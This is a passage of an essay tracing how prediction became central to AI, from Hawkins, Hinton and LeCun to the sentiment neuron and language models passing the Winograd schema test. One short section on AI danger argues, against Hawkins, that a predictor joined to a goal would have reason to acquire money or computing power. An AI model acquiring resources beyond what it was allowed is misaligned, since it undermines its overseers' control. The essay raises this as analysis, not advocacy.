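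Hawkins's later theory gives movement a much larger role. *The Thousand Brains Project* (Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins, 2024) describes a plan to build AI that learns by moving its sensors through the world. In this theory, each of the neocortex's thousands of columns learns its own models of whole objects. A column connected to a fingertip might learn where a cup's handle is relative to its rim. It can then predict what the finger will feel after its next movement. Columns that sense different parts of the cup "vote" on what the object is, so together they can identify it faster than any of them could alone.

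The project's software, Monty, works in a similar way. Its first experimental results appeared in *Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025), which reports that Monty recognises objects robustly, and does so faster when it chooses its movements well and several modules vote. It also compares favourably with deep learning in the computing needed to recognise an object, especially when it explores the object efficiently. These properties are useful for a robot, but recognising objects is much narrower than the general intelligence Hawkins set out to explain.

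In January 2025 Numenta turned the Thousand Brains Project into an independent nonprofit with Viviane Clay as director and seven full-time employees. Hawkins became an adviser and board member. In *2026 and Beyond* (2025), a talk on the project's mission, Hawkins lists its principles as learning through movement, structured models, many modules working in parallel, continuous learning, and low power and data requirements. The goals for 2026 were to attract more contributors, build a platform and add capabilities.

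The work was still at an early stage in 2026. The Thousand Brains Project's *Q2 Roadmap and Q1 Review* (2026) lists 197 additions to Monty's code in three months, a working prototype that uses the physics simulator MuJoCo, and progress on modelling objects made up of other objects. In the project's question session, *Meet Monty 2026* (2025), people asked how the team would extend Monty to abstract thought and planning, and whether it would work at a larger scale. By then, language models had made much more progress on abstract tasks, without a body or any close resemblance to the neocortex.

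### Language models and the danger of AI

Clay and colleagues attribute most of AI's rapid progress over the previous decade to the growing scale of deep learning. They argue that building systems that work well in varied real-world environments is still a significant challenge, and they present their own approach as "alternative, complementary". Their position is milder than that of Hawkins in 2004, when he expected AI researchers to keep failing as long as they ignored the differences between computers and brains.

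Language models, which are large networks that learn by predicting text, fit much of Hawkins's 2004 recipe. Hawkins and Blakeslee wanted a machine to learn a model of its world by observation, without facts or rules written in by programmers, and they allowed that its senses and its world might be quite unlike a person's. But they also thought that a machine would need most of the experiences and emotions of a real human, and a humanlike life, to pass the Turing test. The models that passed it in Jones and Bergen's experiments had none of these, only human writing, further training and instructions to play a part. Hawkins was more accurate about the power of prediction than about what a predictor would need to learn from.

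In *On Intelligence* he also argued that intelligent machines would be among the "least dangerous, most beneficial" technologies ever developed. He wrote that people who fear such machines will seek power confuse intelligence with the drives of the older brain, such as fear and ambition. In his view, a machine with only the equivalent of a neocortex would have no desires and, like a car, would not resent its work. He added that intelligence doesn't give a machine the ability to copy itself.

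Hawkins was right that intelligence and motives are separate, as AIXI and its reward-avoiding "twin sister" show. But because they are separate, engineers can connect a good predictor to almost any goal, so his argument covers only machines that do nothing but predict. A machine that needs money or computing power to reach its goal has a reason to acquire them, even if it feels no ambition.

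## Prediction as the main source of learning in deep learning, 2011–2017

Hawkins wanted AI researchers to copy the brain closely. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two pioneers of neural networks, were willing to use training methods that brains may not use, but they agreed with Hawkins that an intelligent system has to learn mostly by predicting its own input. Few people held this view in the mid-2010s, even in deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. Most of the field's successes came from supervised learning, in which people label every example, and the most famous came from reinforcement learning. Hinton and LeCun usually called learning from unlabelled data "unsupervised" or "predictive" learning. The term "self-supervised" became common later.

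### Hinton's count of synapses

Hinton gave a short numerical argument for prediction in a Reddit question session in November 2014 (KDnuggets, *Geoff Hinton AMA*, 2014). He reasoned that the human brain has about 10^14 synapses and a person lives for about 10^9 seconds, which makes 10^5 synapses for every second of life. He concluded that people must do a lot of unsupervised learning, because only the senses supply anything like "10^5 dimensions of constraint per second". *A Path to AI* (LeCun, 2017) quotes the argument in full and adds that Hinton had been making it since the late 1970s.

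A parent who named an object every second, choosing from a thousand names, would give a child about 10 bits of information per second. If setting each synapse takes one bit, that is one ten-thousandth of the rate the argument requires. Rewards such as food and praise come less often and carry less information. The eyes and ears deliver far more, and a learner can use all of it by trying to predict what it will see and hear next.

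This argument is weak because it assumes that a learner needs about as much information as it has connections. Hinton later described an experiment that counts against this assumption, in an interview with the psychologist Stephen Hanson for AIhub's *What is AI?* (2022). If each movement of the eyes to a new point counts as one training example, a person gets about 10 billion examples in a lifetime, or one for about every 10,000 synapses. To get a similar ratio, Hinton trained a network with about half a billion parameters on MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits, and it worked. The labels contain only about 200,000 bits, so the network had about 2,500 parameters for every bit of label. Hinton's explanation was that such a network very quickly stops making errors on its training examples and then stops learning, before it can fit accidental patterns.

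The information a learner needs depends on how much it has to know, which may be far fewer bits than it has connections. Landauer estimated that human long-term memory holds about 10^9 bits, which is only one bit per second of life, and the parent in the example could supply that. But he was estimating what people remember, and seeing or walking may require much more knowledge. Hinton also came to doubt that the amount of knowledge has to match the number of connections. In an exchange with the journalist Scott Pelley that Digital Scholarship reproduces, he pointed out that the biggest chatbots had about a trillion connections, one hundredth as many as a brain, yet knew far more than any person.

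Hinton gave a better argument, which doesn't depend on counting synapses, in *Learning to represent visual input* (2010). An image results from causes such as an object's shape, its position and the lighting. The object's name is a tiny fraction of the information in the image, and it is usually much easier to work out from the object's shape than from the raw pixels. With enough computing power, it therefore makes sense to learn about the causes of images first and the names afterwards. A child who already sees cups as separate solid objects needs to hear the word "cup" only a few times. This argument explains why prediction could reduce the number of labels needed, but it doesn't imply that labels alone could never be enough.

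### LeCun's cake

LeCun, then at Facebook and New York University, turned the argument into an image that became famous in the field. In a keynote at the NIPS machine-learning conference in December 2016, he compared intelligence to a cake. His slides from the following month give the amount of information that the machine has to predict in each kind of learning:

| Part of the cake | Kind of learning | What the machine predicts | Information |
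| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cherry | Reinforcement learning | An occasional reward, which is one number | A few bits for some samples |
| Icing | Supervised learning | A category or a few numbers | 10 to 10,000 bits per sample |
| Sponge | Unsupervised or predictive learning | Any part of the input from any other part, such as the next frames of a video | Millions of bits per sample |

LeCun thought machines lacked common sense and would have to acquire it by observing how the world works. He defined common sense as the ability to fill in blanks. For example, anyone who reads "Mike picked up his bag and left the room" knows that the bag left the room too and that Mike probably used the door, although the sentence mentions neither.

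The slides state that "the essence of intelligence is the ability to predict", and the Institute for Advanced Study's announcement of a lecture that LeCun gave a year later, *Yann LeCun* (2017), uses nearly the same words. But the machine that LeCun proposed did more than predict. An "actor" proposes actions, a simulator predicts what would happen after each one, and a "critic" predicts the cost of the results. The system then takes the action with the lowest predicted cost. Part of the objective that defines these costs would be fixed as a safeguard, and the machine would learn the rest from its human trainers. This division of labour is close to AIXI's, with prediction as one component beside planning and a goal.

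### Raw bits and useful bits

On one of his slides, LeCun warned about the millions of bits in the bottom row: "But these are unreliable bits!" A video records the exact brightness of every leaf on a tree, but a system that predicted all of it would learn very little more about the world than one that knew the leaves were moving in the wind. Mahoney had made the same point about recorded speech. The number of bits in the data is an upper limit on what a learner can get from it, but a poor measure of how much of that is worth knowing.

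Networks trained to predict video by minimizing squared error also produced blurred images when the future was uncertain. Suppose someone lets go of a pen balanced on its tip, and it is equally likely to fall left or right. A pixel that the pen would cover in only one of these cases is equally likely to end up black (0) or white (1). If the network predicts 1, its squared error is 0 half the time and 1 the other half, an average of 0.5. If it predicts 0.5, a medium grey, the squared error is always 0.25. Training therefore leads the network to predict grey wherever the pen might land, and the result is a blurred picture of two faint pens, which matches neither outcome.

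LeCun hoped to solve this with adversarial training, in which one network generates a possible future and another is trained to distinguish it from a real one. A blurred picture is easy to recognise as fake, so the first network learns to produce a single sharp outcome. LeCun called the method extremely promising but admitted that video prediction was still far from solved. Piekniewski (2016), who was working on a different predictive model of vision, was much less impressed. *Yann LeCun lecture at CMU, 11.2016, a few comments* describes adversarial training as only "patching holes" in a flawed approach, because it forces the system to invent details that its input does not contain.

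Text avoids the problem, because a language model can give "left" and "right" a probability of one half each. The abstract of LeCun's keynote, reposted as *Yann LeCun* (2017), lists text alongside images and videos as data to learn from, but nearly all of his examples came from vision and physics, such as a network that predicted how a stack of blocks would fall. He expected predictive learning to rely mainly on video, but it worked first with text.

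LeCun's comparison still applies to the two stages of training a modern language model. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out that pretraining gives a model feedback on every token, while in reinforcement learning it may have to write tens of thousands of tokens to find out whether one answer was right. A pass-or-fail result also carries at most one bit of information on average, and usually less. It carries a full bit if the model passes half the time, but only about 0.01 bits if the model passes once in a thousand attempts, because nearly every attempt fails and the model learns almost nothing from another failure.

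A reward provides few bits, but they can be valuable because they concern exactly what the developer wants, such as a program that works. Most of the bits in pretraining concern an author's choice of words. The cake analogy shows where most of the information comes from, but not which part contributes most to a finished system's abilities.

### Recurrent networks that write

The link between text prediction and intelligence had reached deep learning by 2011. In *Generating Text with Recurrent Neural Networks*, published that year, Sutskever, Martens and Hinton trained a network to predict text one character at a time. They gave better file compression and help for disabled computer users as practical reasons for the work. They added, "more speculatively", that compressing text to its limit requires an understanding that is "equivalent to intelligence", and cited Hutter's prize. Ilya Sutskever,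 then a student of Hinton's in Toronto, later co-founded OpenAI.

They argued that learning vocabulary, grammar and shallow associations, such as "milk" often occurring soon after "cow", improves a model only up to a point, and that further improvement requires understanding the meaning. They did not say where that point was, and the Hutter Prize suggests that a model can improve a lot before reaching it.

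A recurrent network keeps a list of numbers, its hidden state, as a summary of the text so far, and updates it after every character. Such networks were very hard to train. To learn that an early character matters later, the training method has to pass an error signal back through all the steps in between. If each step shrinks the signal to 90% of its size, less than a 30,000th of it is left after 100 steps. Sutskever and colleagues used a more powerful training method that copes with the shrinking signal, and they also changed the network's design so that each character has its own rule for updating the state. After "fix" or "break", for example, an "i" probably begins the ending "ing", so the next letter is likely to be "n". Neither the verb nor the "i" is strong evidence for the "n" by itself, and the new design made it easier for the network to learn such combinations.

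The network had 1,500 hidden units and 4.9 million parameters, and it trained for five days on eight GPUs. The researchers compared it with PAQ and with the sequence memoizer, a statistical model that uses exact matches of any length. These are the results in bits per character on text that the models had not seen:

| Text | Sequence memoizer | PAQ without its dictionary | Network, 100 MB of text | Network, about 1 GB |
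| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia, without markup | 1.66 | 1.51 | 1.60 | 1.55 |
| *New York Times* | 1.49 | 1.38 | 1.48 | 1.47 |
| Machine-learning papers | 1.33 | 1.22 | 1.31 | not available |

PAQ was clearly the best predictor, even though the researchers had turned off its English dictionary. But the network had learned some things that PAQ had not. Given the opening "(ABC et al", it tended to add a year and then close the bracket. Without the opening bracket, it put the year in brackets, although it had never seen an author called ABC. PAQ made no such distinction, because its models rely on exact matches with earlier text. In another test, the network had to put seven words from *Anna Karenina* back in order, given the two words on either side. It chose the right one of 5,040 possible orders 34% of the time, compared with 27% for the sequence memoizer.

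The network compressed text less well than PAQ, but its design had much more room to improve, so code length alone is an incomplete way to compare them. Sutskever and colleagues wrote that brute force might be enough to do much better if someone could train a network with millions of units and billions of connections. At the time, the network wrote text that was mostly grammatical but didn't make sense. When asked to continue "The meaning of life is", it began with "the tradition of the ancient human reproduction".

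In *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* (2016), Rafal Józefowicz and colleagues at Google made a more definite claim, that a language model trained on a large amount of text absorbs knowledge that the text contains. According to a later paper by Józefowicz, they also argued that scores on small collections such as the Hutter Prize's Wikipedia file depend mostly on how well researchers prevent a network from memorising its training data. If so, the standard benchmarks were too small to show what a language model could learn.

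### The sentiment neuron

In April 2017, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, all by then at OpenAI, published *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. It reported the clearest evidence so far that a network trained only to predict text can learn something about its meaning. Earlier systems that learned from unlabelled text had been rather bad at judging whether a review was positive or negative. Radford and colleagues suspected that this was partly because researchers had trained them on novels and then tested them on reviews of consumer goods. They therefore trained their own network on 82 million Amazon product reviews, or 38 billion bytes of text.

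The average review has about 460 bytes, or 3,700 raw bits. By LeCun's count, that is in the same range as the labels in supervised learning and far less than a video contains. It is still thousands of times more than the one bit in a "positive" or "negative" label.

The network was a single-layer LSTM with 4,096 units and a design related to the 2011 one. It read the reviews once, predicting each byte from the ones before, which took about a month on four GPUs. In the end it needed 1.12 bits per byte. To test what it had learned, Radford and colleagues did the following:

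1. They had the trained network read a review and recorded the final values of its 4,096 units.
2. They trained a simple linear classifier to predict the review's label from those numbers, without changing the network.
3. They set a penalty that made the classifier ignore as many of the numbers as it could.

On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a standard set of sentences from film reviews, this method was right 91.8% of the time. The best earlier system, a combination of 30 models, scored 90.2%. Of the 6,920 labelled sentences available, the method needed only a dozen to match some of the older systems and a few hundred to beat them all. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) reported that it needed 30 to 100 times fewer labels than earlier systems.

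The researchers found that the classifier relied almost entirely on one unit, whose value rose during positive passages and fell during negative ones. On film reviews from IMDb, a threshold on this unit alone was right 92.3% of the time, and adding the other 4,095 units raised accuracy only to 92.88%. The unit also affected what the network wrote. When the researchers held it at a high value, the network produced reviews such as "Best hammock ever!", and when they held it at a low value, it mostly produced complaints. Some of the complaints included a cheerful sentence, perhaps because the training data had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

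OpenAI said it was "very surprised" that predicting characters had led the network to the concept of sentiment, according to Futurism's *The Sentiment Neuron*. The researchers had not specified that reviews express sentiment, or even that text consists of words, and before the experiment it was unclear whether a task as low-level as predicting the next byte could teach a network anything so abstract.

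The model probably learned to track sentiment because doing so lets it encode reviews in fewer bits. Suppose that half of all reviews are positive, and that after "This product is" the word "great" has a probability of 20% in positive reviews and 1% in negative ones. A model that doesn't track sentiment would give "great" a probability of about 10.5% in every review, and encoding the word would take 3.3 bits. A model that tracks sentiment would need only 2.3 bits in a positive review. Sentiment also helps predict many other words in the review, so it is useful to store it from one sentence to the next. Radford and colleagues proposed this explanation but said it was an open question why a single unit held so much of the information. They suggested that the way an LSTM updates each unit separately might encourage this.

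### Where it stopped improving

The same network did less well when the test moved away from short reviews:

| Test | Radford and colleagues | Rival method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stanford sentences, positive or negative | 91.8% | 90.2% |
| Stanford sentences, five grades of sentiment | 52.9% | 53.6% |
| IMDb reviews, all units | 92.88% | 94.09% |
| Yelp reviews | 95.22% | 95.64% |
| Similarity in meaning of image captions (correlation) | 0.79 | 0.87 |

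On Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses, accuracy levelled off after about ten labelled examples, and ten thousand times as many added little more than one percentage point. A simple classifier that counted short word sequences did slightly better when trained on all 598,000 examples.

Radford and colleagues called this a "capacity ceiling" and gave several reasons for it. People on Yelp write about hospitality and atmosphere, which hardly matter for products. The network worked byte by byte, so in a long review it gave too much weight to the last few sentences. The linear classifier could only use what the network had already learned, while a system trained for the task could keep improving. Captions such as "A sea turtle is hunting for fish" were even less like Amazon reviews than Yelp reviews were. The researchers suggested larger networks and a wider mix of text, which is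 roughly what OpenAI later tried with its GPT models.

*Interpretability and Feature Representations* (2025) re-examines the sentiment neuron and urges caution about explaining a network through single neurons. It cites evidence that networks with easily interpretable neurons are not necessarily better, and that relying on such neurons may be a sign of overfitting. This caution applies to claims about how the network represents sentiment, but it doesn't affect the accuracy scores, which show only that the network contains information about sentiment.

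Radford and colleagues concluded that ordinary language modelling "is sufficient to learn high-quality representations". This claim of sufficiency is much weaker than Mahoney's or Bowery's. The network produced a useful summary of a review, but people still had to supply labels and a classifier to use it.

A month later, Laura, Masi and Argerich (2017), in *From Imitation to Prediction, Data Compression vs Recurrent Neural Networks*, tried the same kind of task with PAQ. They thought that finding the most compact model of any data would be a sign of intelligence, "perhaps even of General Artificial Intelligence", so the best compressor should also be good at language tasks. They had PAQ compress about 10,000 positive film reviews and, separately, about 10,000 negative ones. They then added each test review R to both sets and called it positive if

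C(P, R) − C(P) < C(N, R) − C(N)

where C is the compressed size, P the positive reviews and N the negative ones. PAQ was right 77.2% of the time, compared with 70.9% for a neural network from Stanford that reads sentence structure.

That network was a weak baseline. On reviews from the same collection, the simple word-sequence classifier that Radford and colleagues used for comparison scored 91.87%, and their single unit did better. PAQ had about 20,000 labelled reviews to learn from and had predicted text better than a neural network in 2011, but its knowledge was in a form that was hard to reuse. Laura and colleagues saw another sign of this when they trained both kinds of system on the Bible and had them generate text. Their copy ended with an index, which spoiled PAQ's text but made no noticeable difference to the neural network's. PAQ had adapted to whatever it processed last, which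 works well for compressing a file but poorly for learning what a whole book is like.

### What the leading laboratories were doing

The sentiment neuron was a small project at a time when the leading laboratories put most of their effort into reinforcement learning. Google's DeepMind had followed its Atari program with AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned the game in 2017 entirely by playing against itself. OpenAI, founded at the end of 2015, also began by focusing on reinforcement learning. In 2016 it released Gym, a collection of games and other tasks for testing reinforcement learning, and in August 2017 its program beat professional players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2.

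These laboratories had good reasons to work on games. A game provides a clear score and unlimited practice, and a program can become better at it than the people it learns from. A language model that could tell good reviews from bad ones looked unimpressive beside a program that had beaten a world-class Go player. AlphaGo Zero also avoided LeCun's objection that rewards carry too little information. It learned to predict both the winner of each game and how likely its own search was to choose each of the 362 possible moves, so it learned much more from every position than it would have from a win or a loss alone.

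LeCun said the cake analogy was "not a jab" at reinforcement learning, which Facebook's laboratory also worked on, winning a competition in the shooting game Doom in 2016. He argued that reinforcement learning without a predictive model worked in games but "doesn't really work in the real world", where a machine can't crash a car thousands of times to learn how to drive.

Computing budgets roughly indicate the field's priorities. Gwern, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, cites an estimate of 1,860 petaflop/s-days for AlphaGo Zero, where one petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a whole day. Four GPUs of the type that Radford and colleagues used could do at most about 1.3 petaflop/s-days in a month, less than a thousandth as much. GPT-3, in 2020, needed only about twice as much as AlphaGo Zero. The computing power for a very large language model was therefore nearly available in 2017,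 but hardly anyone thought it was the best use of the money. In 2020 Gwern wrote of LeCun's cake that "the cake layers are finally rising", but he described the belief that simple networks become intelligent with enough scale as a still unpopular view held by a few pioneers.

Still, the two programmes overlapped. Sutskever helped lead OpenAI while it worked on games, and he co-wrote the papers on the 2011 network and the sentiment neuron. Hinton also kept to his old argument. VentureBeat's *Geoffrey Hinton discusses how AI might inform our understanding of the brain* reports that he expected future AI systems to be mostly unsupervised.

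### Unsupervised learning as compression

In a talk at Berkeley in August 2023, Sutskever explained why predicting unlabelled data should help with other tasks. Li and colleagues mention the talk as an example of using compression to explain why unsupervised learning succeeds. In supervised learning, theory guarantees that a network will probably do well on new examples of the same kind if it gets its training examples right and has few enough parameters for the number of those examples. Unsupervised learning has no such guarantee, because the network is trained to predict text and then used for a different task.

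Sutskever's answer was to imagine compressing two sets of data together. Let X be the unlabelled text and Y the data for the task that people care about. A good enough compressor will use any pattern in X that also occurs in Y, so the additional cost of Y,

C(X, Y) − C(X)

will be as low as the shared patterns allow. The ideal compressor would reach the Kolmogorov complexity, and Sutskever treated large neural networks as practical approximations to it.

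The sentiment neuron shows how the saving works. Without any other information, a thousand labels, half of them positive, take 1,000 bits to encode. If one unit in the network predicts 92.3% of them correctly, they take about 390 bits. Specifying that unit out of 4,096 takes only 12 bits, and setting the threshold takes a few more, so almost the whole saving remains. This also helps explain why a handful of labelled examples was enough. The network had already learned the concept, so the labels were needed only to identify which unit to use.

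The argument explains much of why prediction is useful, but it applies to an ideal compressor, and real networks may miss patterns that X and Y share. X and Y may also share very little, as the product reviews and the image captions did. A low code length also does not ensure that the knowledge is easy to reuse, as the comparison with PAQ shows.

### LeCun's case against text alone

LeCun still believes in prediction but rejects the systems that made it successful. In *Objective-Driven AI*, slides for a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024) writes that self-supervised learning "works great", but that predicting the data itself works only for text and other input made of separate symbols. His reason is still the blurred pen. For video, he now wants networks to predict an abstract description of what will happen, such as "the pen falls over", and leave out details nobody could predict.

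LeCun's objection to language models follows from the agent he outlined in 2017. In an interview published as *Most of today's AI approaches will never lead to true intelligence*, he said text prediction "may be a component of a future intelligent system" but thought it was "missing essential pieces". His position was much the same by 2025 and 2026. According to a profile attached to the recording of an older lecture, *IJCAI-ECAI 2018, Yann LeCun Learning World Models* (2018), he considers language models useful for writing code and finding information, but not a path to human-level intelligence, and he has left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist.

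LeCun wants a model that predicts the effects of actions, so that a machine can search for the action that produces a particular result. In an interview in the journal *Daedalus* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he gives the example of a chemist looking for a material that separates hydrogen from oxygen with a certain amount of energy. With a good predictive model, a computer could work backwards from the desired property to the changes that would produce it. He thinks the same method applies to treating patients and controlling robots.

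This argument is strong where the relevant facts are physical and people seldom write them down, such as how hard to grip a wet glass. It is weaker for work that people do mostly in text. A programmer's commands and the computer's responses both appear in writing, so a model that learns to predict these records also learns to predict what an action will do. In that sense, a language model can already be a limited world model of the kind LeCun asks for. Developers have also added images and reinforcement learning to language models, which makes his claim about text alone harder to test, because if these systems reach human level, he can say that the additions provided what text lacked.

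## Sceptics of learning meaning from text, and the Winograd schema test

LeCun doubts that text alone can teach a machine enough about the physical world. Decades earlier, philosophers had raised the more basic objection that a program which only handles symbols can't know what any of them mean. This could be true even of a program that uses language as well as a person does, so the objection doesn't imply that any particular machine will fail. In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test that he expected programs relying on the statistics of text to fail. By 2020, language models scored close to humans on it.

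### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argued against the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands language. One program of the time, from Roger Schank's group at Yale, answered questions about short stories. In a typical story, a man's hamburger arrives burned to a crisp and he storms out without paying. The program could answer that he didn't eat the hamburger, although the story never says so.

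Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley who knew no Chinese, imagined doing such a program's work by hand. He sits in a locked room with a set of rules in English, and people outside pass in stories and questions in Chinese, which are meaningless squiggles to him. The rules identify the squiggles only by their shapes and tell him which ones to send back. They work so well that nobody can tell his answers from a native speaker's. Yet he doesn't understand a word of Chinese, and a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks. Searle concluded that no program is enough by itself to produce understanding.

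The most common reply is that Searle is only one part of a system, and that the whole system, with its rules and scratch paper, understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. His answer assumes that nothing going on inside a person can understand something the person doesn't, which his critics deny. Other critics propose putting the computer in a robot with a camera and arms. Searle replies that this only gives him more symbols to handle, since he wouldn't know that some of them came from a camera.

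Searle assumes from the start that the program performs perfectly, and argues that it still would not understand. He agreed that people would be right to credit a robot with a mind if it behaved like a person, until they learned how it worked. No test score can therefore count against his argument, and the argument gives no reason to expect that a machine trained to predict text will be bad at anything.

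### The dictionary and the blind person

*The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) comes closer to a claim about performance. Harnad asked how someone could learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition leads only to more Chinese words. A person who already speaks another language might manage it, as people who decipher ancient scripts do, because they can draw on their experience of the world. Harnad thought that someone learning a first language could not, and that a program with only symbols is in the same position. He suggested that this handicap might explain why symbolic AI had achieved so little.

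Harnad proposed connecting the simplest words to the senses. A system that has learned to recognise horses and stripes can then learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes". He thought neural networks were good candidates for learning to recognise such categories, and he didn't count them as symbol systems. But a neural language model trained only on text still has the dictionary reader's problem, because it can connect words only to other words.

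Mahoney and Hutter, who wanted to test AI by compressing Wikipedia, had to answer this objection. Mahoney replied that a blind person can say that the sky is blue after hearing it from others. In his view, a learner can pick up from language whatever a written test can examine. Swimming and recognising a face are different, but no written test can check whether someone can do them. Hutter argues in the Human Knowledge Compression Contest answers that novels describe many scenes, such as a white house to the right of a tree, and that with enough of these descriptions a learner could work out how the objects are arranged without seeing a picture. His example of a person who learned this way is Helen Keller, the deaf and blind American writer.

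Keller's case is weaker evidence than it seems, because she could touch, smell and taste, and she learned the word "water" while feeling water run over her hand. Her case and the blind person's show that a person can learn meaning without one or two senses, but a text compressor has no senses.

Hutter's point about descriptions is better. A story that puts the house left of the tree and the tree left of the well is unlikely to put the house right of the well later, and a predictor that has learned this saves bits. But suppose someone had swapped "left" and "right" in every text ever written. A learner with only those texts couldn't notice the swap, and would answer every written question correctly by the texts' standards, but a robot following the learner's directions would turn the wrong way. So Mahoney can be right about written tests even if Harnad is right that something is missing.

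### The trophy and the suitcase

Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern (2012), in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, wanted a replacement for the Turing test, in which a program can hide its ignorance behind jokes and evasive answers. They named their test after Terry Winograd, whose doctoral thesis of 1972 contained the original example. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in one or two words:

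- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

The program has to decide what "it" refers to. With "big" the answer is the trophy, and with "small" the answer is the suitcase. Because the examiners pick one sentence from each pair at random, a rule that ignores the changed word, such as always choosing the first noun, will be right only half the time.

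The designers also had to rule out clues in the changed word itself. "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" would be useless as a test, because a program could work out what "they" refers to by counting how often "pregnant" appears near "women" and near "pills". They rejected a sentence about a racing car and a school bus because "fast" is similarly associated with racing cars. But trophies and suitcases can both be big or small, so counting which words occur together shouldn't help. Levesque and colleagues called such sentences "Google-proof". They believed a program would have to reason from knowledge such as the fact that an object can't fit into a container smaller than itself.

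At its strongest, "The Winograd Schema Challenge" claimed that anything able to answer a series of these questions was very probably thinking in the full sense. It dismissed the Chinese room on the ground that a system with such complex behaviour and no understanding would probably not fit in the universe. That reply works against a machine that looks up every answer in a table, but Searle's argument allows any program, including a compact one. The paper described explicit knowledge and reasoning as the likely route to success, but added that if statistics over large collections of text worked better, "so be it".

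The test was hard to write. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the schemas, managed about three an hour, and the standard collection has only 273 sentences. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that people tested on about half of these sentences answered 92% correctly. Levesque lectured on the test, under the title "On Our Best Behaviour", when he accepted a research prize in 2013.

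### The sceptics' position by early 2018

Six programs entered the only Winograd schema contest, held in 2016. The organisers began with 60 ambiguous pronouns from books and other published texts, which were easier to collect than true schemas. The best program got 58% right. Most of the others had only the knowledge needed for the examples already published, and did no better than chance on new ones.

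A 2019 experiment suggests that the builders of such programs could write the logic but had no reliable way to obtain the facts it needed. One reasoning program solved 84% of the schemas when people analysed the sentences and supplied the background knowledge, but fewer than half when software did the analysis.

In March 2017 the economist Robin Hanson published *Better Babblers* on the blog Overcoming Bias. He described writing as knowing which words go together, first in pairs, then in threes, and so on up to very complex patterns that depend on deep knowledge. He expected machines to get slowly better at "babbling", his word for talk that relies mostly on the simpler patterns, though in many areas this would still be far from human ability. He believed that much human talk is babbling too, including small talk and many inspirational lectures. In eighteen years as a professor, he had found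 that the typical student learned mostly which words go together. When the correct answer to an exam question differed from the one those associations suggested, most students got it wrong.

Hanson predicted that machines would imitate poor student essays and that schools would struggle to stop students from using them. Both predictions came true within six years, after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He was less accurate about where machines would stop improving. His exam question works much like a Winograd schema, in which the obvious association doesn't help, and language models soon learned to answer those too.

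At the end of the period, Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, made the fullest sceptical case in *Deep Learning* (2018). He listed ten limits of deep learning and argued that it needed help from other methods to reach general intelligence. He wrote that networks required huge numbers of examples, while a person can learn a new word from one definition. For example, anyone who is told that a "schmister" is a sister aged between 10 and 21 can say at once whether they have one. Networks were also easy to mislead. When researchers added an irrelevant sentence to passages in a reading test, the average accuracy of sixteen systems fell from 75% to 36%.

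Marcus traced many of these faults to one weakness, which he had demonstrated in 1997. He trained small networks to copy binary numbers but showed them only even ones. They copied some new even numbers correctly but failed on odd ones, turning 15 into 14. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the examples fitted two rules equally well: copy all the digits, or copy all but the last and write 0 there. Unlike the networks, a person assumes the first rule, and Solomonoff's predictor would normally favour it too, because that rule has the shorter program.

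He thought that common sense lay outside the scope of deep learning. As far as he knew, nobody had tried to use deep learning for questions such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt. Learning from unlabelled data, as Hinton and LeCun proposed, seemed useful to him but not a solution in itself.

### From 64% to 90%

Later in 2018, Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le of Google tried a simple method that needs only a language model. They replaced the pronoun with each candidate and checked which version the model gave the higher probability. Suppose the model gives "big" a probability of 20% after "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because the trophy is too", and 5% if the second "trophy" is changed to "suitcase". Encoding "big" takes 2.3 bits in the first case and 4.3 in the second, so the program chooses the trophy. Any good predictor of text, including a compressor, can take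 the test this way.

Kocijan and colleagues collected the scores on the 273 sentences. Some of the systems were fine-tuned, meaning that researchers trained them further on similar pronoun problems:

| Year | System | Fine-tuned on pronoun problems | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | Hand-written rules | no | 57.1% |
| 2018 | Trinh and Le's LSTMs | no | 63.7% |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | no | 70.7% |
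| 2019 | BERT | yes | 72.5% |
| 2019 | RoBERTa | yes | 90.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | no | 88.3% |
| | People (143 of the sentences) | | 92.1% |

GPT-3's score matters most for the idea that prediction can produce intelligence, because it was trained only to predict text. But 88% is less impressive than it sounds, because each question has only two choices. A program that could solve 77% of the questions and chose at random on the rest would get about the same score.

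Simple word associations can't explain the result. Critics found that 37 of the 273 sentences were not Google-proof. In one, a storm blows a tree through the roof of a house and the owner has to get "it" repaired, and the word "repaired" is associated with roofs much more than with trees. But a program that solved all 37 and guessed the others would score only about 57%.

Memorisation is harder to rule out, because the schemas had been on the web for years before GPT-3's training. But in June 2019 another neural system scored 89% on a related test built from unpublished schemas, so not every high score depended on having seen the answers.

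Levesque and colleagues were therefore wrong to think that the statistics of text could not resolve the pronouns in these sentences. They had in mind the number of search results for a phrase, a measure that Kocijan and colleagues now call "much too simple". A neural language model can use the whole sentence. Texts mention many things that don't fit into boxes, bags and cars. The regularity in these examples reflects a fact about containers, that the thing going in is the one that's too big, and a model that has learned it can encode the next example in fewer bits.

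### Whether the scores showed common sense

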